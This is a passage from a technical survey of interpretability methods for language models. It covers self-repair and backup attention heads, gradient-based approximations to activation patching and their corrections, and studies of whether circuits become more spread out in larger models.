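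The neurons responsible for self-repair change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clean explanation, and that some of it may be a by-product of ablations that push the model into states no real input would produce.

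Rushing and Nanda also suggest why real backups might exist. Many heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and removing the signal that it still needs to be done. In support of this, the backup name movers began copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token heads and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

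### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant component when a researcher ablates either one. Conditional co-ablation, the method Gong and colleagues propose, therefore measures every candidate twice:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and record the change in the logits.
2. Remove the known main heads together. Gong and colleagues call these the primary set.
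3. With the primary set still missing, ablate each candidate again and record the change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

Write z for the logits of the intact model, and use a subscript for whatever is missing. The score of a candidate u, given the primary set S, is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_u)$$

The function ℰ measures the size of a change in the logits. For a change v, it is the variance of v over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability p in the intact model and the result averaged over prompts:

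$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. Because ℰ ignores the direction of a change, a head scores well if its effect grows, even if it becomes more harmful. A head that only subtracts less once the primary set is removed gets a negative score because its effect has shrunk, so the method misses it.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as the primary set. The task was to rank the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. They scored each ranking by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

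| Ranking | When it measures the candidates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a gradient-based approximation to ablation | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | After removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Gradient-based approximation | After removing the name movers | 0.767 |
| How closely a head's activity follows that of the name movers | Intact model | 0.93 |
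| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

The high AUROC partly reflects the large number of easy negatives. Four of the eight backups were among the top eight candidates, and about six were in the top twenty. The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by their removal. Removing those sets instead gave an average AUROC of about 0.40. Holding normalisation's scaling factors fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain the result.

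The second-best ranking in the table requires no ablation, only knowledge of which heads are the name movers. So the intact model contains evidence about which heads are likely to be backups, but measuring candidates one at a time doesn't reveal it.

To check that the chosen heads are responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the top eight candidates at their values from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. This suggests that the documented list is incomplete. However, fixing heads' outputs is an imprecise test, and doing so for the heads most active alongside the name movers gave a larger drop of 1.97.

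They then added the top eight heads to the circuit and compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Choosing heads solely by their effect after the removal shrank the gap further, to 0.18, even though only one of those heads was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

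The evidence from other models is also weaker. Conditional co-ablation had a clear advantage in GPT-2 small, but not when Gong and colleagues tested eight models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads from each model, and then ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as random ones. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for AtP*, which uses no measurements taken after the induction heads are removed.

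### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components respond to a signal by a fixed rule, whether or not its source has been ablated. On their account, a model can seem to repair itself without anything switching on, because later components apply the same rule to a weaker signal.

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model reads a factual statement and answers "True" or "False". Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, averaged over several spellings of the answers. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57%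 of the score.

They place every possible intervention on the core on one scale. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5 is a dose of 0, but setting it to zero is a dose of −5, which is far from its value on either statement. Standard ablations don't control the dose. In GPT-2 small, replacing name mover L9H6 with its average gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

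Within that range, Ahmad and colleagues find that the contribution of a later component r is approximately a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

E is the part of the score that disappears when they swap r's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core held at the chosen dose. The intercept, own, is what r contributes without the core's signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is the strength and sign of r's response to the core. They call a component with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight.

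One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an intercept of about −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.79, so it works against the right answer. At the midpoint it contributes −0.39, and with the core fully swapped it contributes roughly zero. A researcher who compared only the intact and fully swapped values would see a gain of 0.8 and might call it repair.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of the cores, chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. This shows that the 68 components respond to the core, but not that a line fits their responses well.

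Each line was fitted to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested at ½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements. This is a fairly easy test because the new doses lie between the old ones. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The response is therefore slightly curved, but a straight line approximates it well. Beyond −1 the response usually levels off, and only ten of the 68 components stayed on their line.

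The slopes were also steeper for components whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, as expected if the coupling exists before any ablation. However, this alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific evidence for the slope.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because deleting a component often shortens the residual stream, while swapping in a partner's value doesn't necessarily do so.

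The method also works on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues swapped name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers, the only ones the swap can affect. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The last, L11H10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also swapped L10H7.

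### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts predict different effects from slightly weakening the main heads. If a backup is dormant until those heads fail, its contribution should rise only once the weakening passes some threshold. Under the dose account, its contribution should change immediately and in proportion to the weakening. Ahmad and colleagues say that a component that had almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and became active only under ablation would count against their account.

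Gong and colleagues have data on this, though they collected it for another purpose. They scaled the three name movers down in steps of a quarter and measured how much worse the model did when they also ablated a backup head:

| Share of name movers' output removed | Average extra loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

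The rise is almost perfectly linear, which favours the dose account over a sudden switch. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could hide sudden switches at different thresholds.

A straight line doesn't rule out a real backup either. To prove that a dormant backup can be invisible in the intact model, Gong and colleagues use an output of q + (1 − q)b, where q is the signal from the main path and b is the backup's activation. When b is 1, ablating the backup lowers the output by 1 − q. This drop is zero when the main path works fully (q = 1) and rises in a straight line to the whole output as q falls to 0. Treating q as the dose gives an intercept of 1 and a slope of −1, so this component would count as a counterweight although it never opposed anything.

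A neuron in layer 24 of the Mistral model behaves much like this. Its intercept is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.19 in favour of the right answer once the core is fully swapped. We can't tell a backup from released opposition by the negative slope alone. The contribution in the intact model can help, because a component that was working against the answer contributes negatively there. L10H7 does, but the backup name movers as a group already add 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers are removed.

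The dose account therefore explains convincingly how compensation grows, at least for moderate interventions, but it is less convincing as an argument that backups are an illusion. It also hasn't been tested on the varied text that Rushing and Nanda used, where prompts don't come in natural pairs.

The results also differ for head L10H6. Gong and colleagues give it as an example of a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of only −0.012 for it, within two standard errors of zero. The experiments aren't equivalent, since one deletes three heads and the other swaps two, and they measure contributions differently. With a different reference run, Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for all ten heads. L10H6 would be a good head for comparing the two procedures directly.

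### Self-repair and model size

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every model family they tried, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The four main models in the dose experiments are about the same size or slightly larger, with 7 to 9 billion. It is unclear from these studies whether self-repair becomes stronger or weaker with size.

The induction test by Gong and colleagues comes closest to a comparison across model sizes. Disabling the heads they selected did 1.9 times as much damage as disabling random heads in Pythia-160M, 6.6 times as much in Pythia-410M and 5.0 times as much in Pythia-1.4B. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ratios were 2.8, 2.9 and 22.5. The ratio shows no steady trend with size, and it mostly reflects how well the method chose heads rather than how much of the behaviour survived.

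Training can affect self-repair even when model size stays the same. In the original Qwen2.5 7B, the compensating components that Ahmad and colleagues tracked restored 22% to 27% of the score lost by swapping the core. In the version trained to follow instructions, they restored 9% to 10%. A comparison across sizes would need to use the same training method, task and type of ablation. It would also need larger models, since none of these experiments tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

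## Faster approximations to patching in large models

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt) for every site that a researcher tests. The number of sites depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Patching each head at one token position at a time multiplies the number of heads by the length of the prompt. The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so a full sweep of that one prompt needs this many passes:

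| Sites | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 5,120 |
| Heads at each token | 2,016 | 71,680 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | about 2.3 million |
| MLP neurons at each token | about 516,000 | about 32 million |

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, timed activation patching on a batch of 32 indirect object prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. It took 0.34 seconds, or about 95 prompts per second. Even at 100 passes per second, the passes in the last row of the table would take nearly four days for Llama 3 70B. Longer prompts take much more time. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron sites in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them all would take about 310 days at the same rate. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the time again, as does testing components in groups.

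### One gradient for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects from gradients. Let F(m) be the output score as a function of one component's activation m, with everything else as in the clean run. Noising replaces m with its corrupted value m′, a change of δ = m′ − m. If F is close to a straight line over this range, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

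$$F(m') - F(m) \approx \nabla F(m) \cdot \delta$$

The estimate is the gradient times the difference between the two activations. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass from the clean score gives the gradient for every component at once. These three passes replace the 32 million in the table. To estimate denoising effects, a researcher takes the gradient from the corrupted run instead.

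The same three passes can also score every connection between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy used these scores to prune the least important connections, and their method recovered circuits better than existing automated methods did (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*).

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. The first comes from the softmax in attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference between their scores. In the clean run x is 6 and the weight is 0.998. In the corrupted run x is −2 and the weight is 0.119, so patching lowers it by 0.88. Attribution patching estimates the change from the slope at x = 6, which is only 0.0025 because the weight is already close to 1.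 It therefore predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which makes the head look irrelevant.

The second failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 1.00 to the score directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. Overestimating the reduction by 10% makes it 0.99, and the estimated total drops to 0.01. Components subject to self-repair may be especially prone to this error.

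Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP*, which adds a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the true fall of 0.88 in the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second fix, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the −0.90 raises the estimate to 1.00, so the average is no longer close to zero. This needs an extra backward pass for each layer. Cancellation may not fully explain why GradDrop helps. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates GradDrop most clearly improved, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third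 had no direct effect.

In tests on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other shortcuts, and AtP* usually improved on it. Only a small minority of components were missed. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top candidates exactly, which removes false positives. To look for remaining false negatives, they patch random subsets of the other components and calculate an upper bound on any effect they have missed. The bound assumes that effects are roughly additive, so it is least reliable where components interact strongly.

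### Adding the second-order term

A more general correction keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$F(m') - F(m) = \nabla F \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the component's activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the product Hδ with a second backward pass, without ever building H. The remainder grows with the cube of the distance, so they also split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The saturated head shows why this can matter:

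| Estimate | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| With the second-order term | −0.10 |
| With the second-order term, in five steps | −0.92 |
| Exact | −0.88 |

The relevant curvature is that of the whole downstream network. Zhang and Wang found it to be 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched neuron's activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates far worse.

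They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The first number is the error for attribution patching, and the second is the error after a five-step correction.

| Model | Indirect objects | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
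| GPT-2 small (124M) | 18.1 → 3.0 | 44.1 → 23.3 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 18.0 | 35.7 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 → 2.9 | – | 41.6 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 0.6 (one step) | 51.7 → 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 3.5 | 19.5 → 6.5 | 53.2 → 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 60.8 → 56.9 |

The error depends much more on the task than on model size. For indirect objects, it stays between 15% and 22% across a 65-fold range of model sizes. For factual recall, it is at least 42% in every model. The factual recall error rises from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, but it is highest at 410 million, and these models come from different families. Within the Pythia family, the median error for MLP neurons (measured before their activation function) was 35.2% at 410 million parameters and 35.4% at 2.8 billion.

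Some of the difference between columns may come from the corruption method, because the indirect object prompts swap names while the other two tasks replace one token with a random one.

Curvature explains only part of the pattern. The five-step correction removes 60% to 84% of the error for indirect objects in four of the five models, but only 6% to 23% for factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single-step correction for indirect objects overshoots and raises the error to 47%. With more steps, the error falls to about 18% and stays there. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients taken along the path from m to m′, levels off at a similar error, with 17.3% after 10 steps and 18.5% after 35. In theory, both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, so the remaining error probably has another source, such as numerical precision or a mismatch between the interventions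 compared.

### What the correction costs

Correcting all components together took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching, for example 2.2 seconds per prompt instead of 0.8 in Pythia-410M. The shortcut has a drawback, however. When every component's change enters one product, the result for component i is

$$\delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

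Only the first term belongs in the correction, because the others describe interactions with components that a single-site patch would not replace. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, derive a similar mixture and give each component's change a random sign, so that the unwanted terms cancel on average. Isolating the first term exactly requires a separate product for each component, which takes more computation than patching the component exactly.

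Exact patching is often practical for whole heads. Patching every head in Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients with ten steps per head would take 10,240 backward passes, and Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. The approximations save far more compute for neurons than for heads.

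Zhang, Zheng and Wang correct the estimates with exact patching. On a given prompt, many neurons' errors have the same sign. They patch 256 neurons per layer exactly, some chosen as a representative sample and the rest because their estimated effects are largest. They then shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. Compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% in Gemma 2 9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer. The total error was about 1% of the total effect in both models, so the method was about as accurate in the larger model.

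Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less dependable. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for indirect objects in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Errors that exact patching shares

Even a perfect approximation would have all the limits of exact single-site patching. Suppose the score is the product of two components' activations, each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the score is an AND of the two. The score is linear in each activation when the other is held fixed, so attribution patching gives the same single-site scores as exact patching. With either method, patching in only one direction, whether clean to corrupted or the reverse, doesn't reveal that the components work together. Removing the approximation error doesn't change this, because that error comes from curvature in the score as one component changes alone, while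 the interaction effect arises because the effect of changing one component depends on changes in the others.

Both problems affect the previous token head L4H11 in GPT-2 small. In Zhang and Wang's test, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction partly repaired this approximation error, raising the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used different corrupted prompts and found that exact noising also ranks this head seventh, but exact denoising ranks it 62nd. Improving the gradient estimate would not remove this disagreement between the two exact methods.

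Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair can also hide components from exact noising, the standard against which they judge their estimates. A researcher can tell which kind of error is involved by patching the doubtful component exactly. If the score changes a lot, the approximation was wrong, but if it stays near zero, the component may still matter as part of a group.

Better estimates of single-site effects usually help find circuits. On a benchmark of circuit faithfulness, Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat two standard gradient methods on both measures in five of six settings. But Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

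### Circuits from regression

Another way to save passes is to avoid interventions altogether. CircuitLasso, a method from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, records activations on many prompts and predicts each later component from the earlier ones. With Zᵢ and Zⱼ for the activations at an earlier and a later location, it finds the weights A that minimise

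$$\|Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and those that survive become the connections of the circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 circuits from a benchmark of small transformers whose true circuits are known. It averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for the best gradient method, and took 16 seconds instead of 49. About 81% of its errors were missed connections. On Gemma 2 9B, it ranked features in one layer by how well they predicted the output. This took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on interventions. That test didn't involve tracing a circuit through several layers, so it is unclear how accurate its circuits would be in a model of that size.

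The weights describe correlations, and Yin and colleagues caution against reading them as exact causal effects. In GPT-2 small, the method linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. This kind of regression also tends to keep just one of several strongly correlated predictors, so it could drop redundant components. The method is therefore better for suggesting connections than establishing them, and researchers would still need to test the important ones by patching.

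### Shared access to very large models

Even three passes require a machine that can hold the model. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, which few academic groups have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. They found that 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

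The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US service that keeps open models loaded on shared servers. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, which sends the service a description of the values to read or replace. The servers carry out these operations during the model's forward pass and return only the requested results, such as a logit difference. In tests on models with up to 66 billion parameters, the network connection added roughly the same delay regardless of model size. The project's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists Llama 3.1 405B among NDIF's models. *eDIF* (Mayer, Lanquillon et al., 2025) describes a pilot of a compatible European cluster hosted at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences.

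These services spare researchers the cost of hosting a model, but they don't reduce the number of passes. An exact sweep of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B still takes 16,128 per prompt. NDIF also can't provide access to the internals of closed models such as Claude or GPT-4 unless their developers adopt the system.

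## Whether circuits spread out as models grow

Larger models take longer to patch because they have more components. Many researchers also expect each behaviour to spread over more components as models grow, which would make its circuit harder to find by testing components one at a time. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies measure spread in different ways.

Whether circuits spread out as models grow can depend on the measure, because a circuit can gain heads while taking up a smaller share of the model. The indirect object circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%. A circuit with ten times as many heads would use 5% of the heads in Llama 3 70B.

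### Multiple-choice answers in a 70B model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the standard methods to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it answered MMLU questions by giving the letter of the right option. The 70B model scored 68%, while the 7B and 1B versions scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 7B model did slightly better (32%) when scored on the text of the answer, so part of its difficulty seems to have been in matching answers to letters.

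Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component added directly to the logit of the right letter, relative to the average of the four letters. Forty-five components (32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching in the activations of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that answer.

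Attention patterns helped sort the heads. "Correct letter" heads attend from the final token to the right letter and copy it. Others attend to all four letters about equally, to one fixed letter, or to the last few tokens. Patching single components also identified a head in layer 24 that adds little to the output directly, but moves information about the right answer's text to the final token, where the correct letter heads use it.

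It was harder to work out what the correct letter heads represent. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, they contributed almost nothing, although the whole model also did badly with numbers. The heads probably use both list position and the identity of particular letters.

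The figure of 45 covers only the components that directly produce the answer. It leaves out most of the earlier processing, including whatever determines which answer is right. The two components with the largest direct contributions also had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not fully explain. The study shows that the last step of a behaviour can involve under 1% of a large model's heads, but it doesn't measure the size of the whole circuit.

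### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

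For indirect objects, they found much the same algorithm in every model from 160 million parameters upwards (the smallest model never learned the task). The main difference was that Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate token heads. But the heads doing each job could change during training. One name mover head in Pythia-160M stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads took its place. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes similar replacements among induction heads in Pythia-160M but not in a 14-million-parameter model, and leaves open what happens in larger ones.

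Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for indirect objects and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. This is weak evidence because Pythia has only six models in that range, and with six points a correlation below about 0.81 is not significant at the 5% level. The averages also include circuits from early in training, when the models couldn't yet do the tasks. And the number of heads rises from 48 to 1,024 over this range, so a circuit can grow while its share of the model shrinks.

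In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied whole layers in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The models had to retrieve something from a text, such as the city where a story takes place. Suppose one prompt tells a story and asks for the city, while another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. They patched the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second. In Pythia-2.8B, patching before layer 13 changed nothing, and patching after layer 27 produced the first prompt's answer. Patching around layer 16 made the model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, with "Paris".

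This worked in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, and in every model for at least some tasks. Models across a 560-fold range of sizes therefore process the question in the middle layers and retrieve the answer in later ones. But the method can't show how many heads retrieve the answer, because it replaces all their inputs at that position at once.

Variengien and Winsor found that the important individual heads in Pythia-2.8B varied with small details of the input. Some heads retrieved the city only if it had a particular name, such as "Cusco". A circuit averaged over many prompts could therefore look widely spread even if the model uses only a few heads on each one.

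### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does. In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which researchers call a key-value head. If a layer has h query heads and n key-value heads, each group contains r = h/n query heads, and query head i computes

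$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

Sharing cuts the memory needed to store keys and values by a factor of r, and most large models now use it or something similar.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, induction on random tokens, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh scored the heads individually, then removed them in order until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The last four columns show how many heads were removed. "Shared facts" are those that all three models in a family can recall, and "own facts" are those that the particular model can recall.

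| Model | Query heads | Query heads per key-value head | Indirect objects | Induction | Shared facts | Own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

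Qwen2.5 needs at most six removals, while Pythia needs up to 135. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits and that large models may be easier to study than people assume.

Venkatesh also describes an abrupt change between model sizes in Qwen2.5. The most important head for factual recall is in layer 4 of the 0.5B model but in layer 0 of the 1.5B and 7B models. Ablating attention in layer 0 reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. The paper's text and table are inconsistent, however. These drops came from ablating a single key-value head according to the text, but all the heads in the layer according to the table. The number of removals for factual recall in the 0.5B model is also eight in the text but one in the table.

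Pythia shows no steady trend with size. The count for indirect objects falls and then rises slightly. From 1.4B to 6.9B, the count for factual recall rises from 50 to 93 on shared facts but falls from 36 to 4 on each model's own facts. Factual recall in Pythia-6.9B therefore looks very spread out on the shared facts and very concentrated on its own. The shared facts are easier, and a model that is confident of an answer can probably lose many heads before the answer changes, so the count probably measures confidence in part.

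Venkatesh found no working induction heads in Pythia-160M, whose loss was much worse than random guessing would give, but the test was probably at fault. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found a small induction circuit in every model tested, including Pythia-160M, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also describes induction heads in that model.

### Problems with the comparison

Removing one head can disable more query heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh ablates a head by setting its values to zero, which in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that shares those values. Six removals in the 7B model could disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The maximum for the 1.5B model is 36, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Measured in query heads, Qwen2.5's advantage on induction could disappear at both sizes.

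The results at layer 0 may instead reflect general damage to the model's processing. Heads in this layer process the tokens before any other component does, so they can't recall a fact about France on their own. But every later layer depends on their output, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B one key-value head serves half of the layer's attention. Venkatesh treats it as a strength that the same head dominates whether the facts are easy or hard, but general damage would produce that pattern too. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer and found no harm, but this doesn't rule out general damage from removing a head in layer 0.

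A better control is to check whether the ablation also harms the prediction of ordinary text. Xu did this in a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in a passage:

| Heads removed from layer 0 | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.71 |
| Four retrieval heads | 15% | 1.82 |
| All 16 | 13% | 3.96 |

The last two rows have almost the same accuracy, but the loss shows that removing four heads mainly disrupts retrieval, while removing all 16 badly damages the model.

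Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Their prompts for factual recall also had different formats. Separating these influences would require models trained identically except for their attention.

Circuits can be large even in models that use grouped-query attention. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three such models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each prompt gave examples of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for bad ones, and the model had to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads retrieve the matching labels. Removing any one of them lowered the log-probability advantage of the right label by at most 0.09, but removing a set of readers together lowered it by 0.74. The final circuits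 for the three models contained between 122 and 189 heads.

Llama 3.2 3B has a similar group of heads that suppress the most recent label. None of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested individually changed the right label's advantage by more than 0.12. Removing 24 suppressing heads together raised that advantage by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

The same circuit looks more concentrated when measured in key-value heads. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels in Qwen3-4B, three of the 72 key-value heads in the main reader layers carried about half the effect. A circuit in a single model can therefore look concentrated or spread out depending on the unit counted.

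### What circuit size measures

Even with the same unit, counting the heads that must be removed to break a behaviour differs from counting the heads needed to perform it. Suppose a behaviour depends on twenty heads. How they combine determines what each measure gives:

| How the heads combine | Removals for 80% damage | Heads needed to keep 80% | Effect restored by ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs all twenty | 1 | 20 | 0% |
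| Any one is enough | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Each adds a twentieth | 16 | 16 | 50% |

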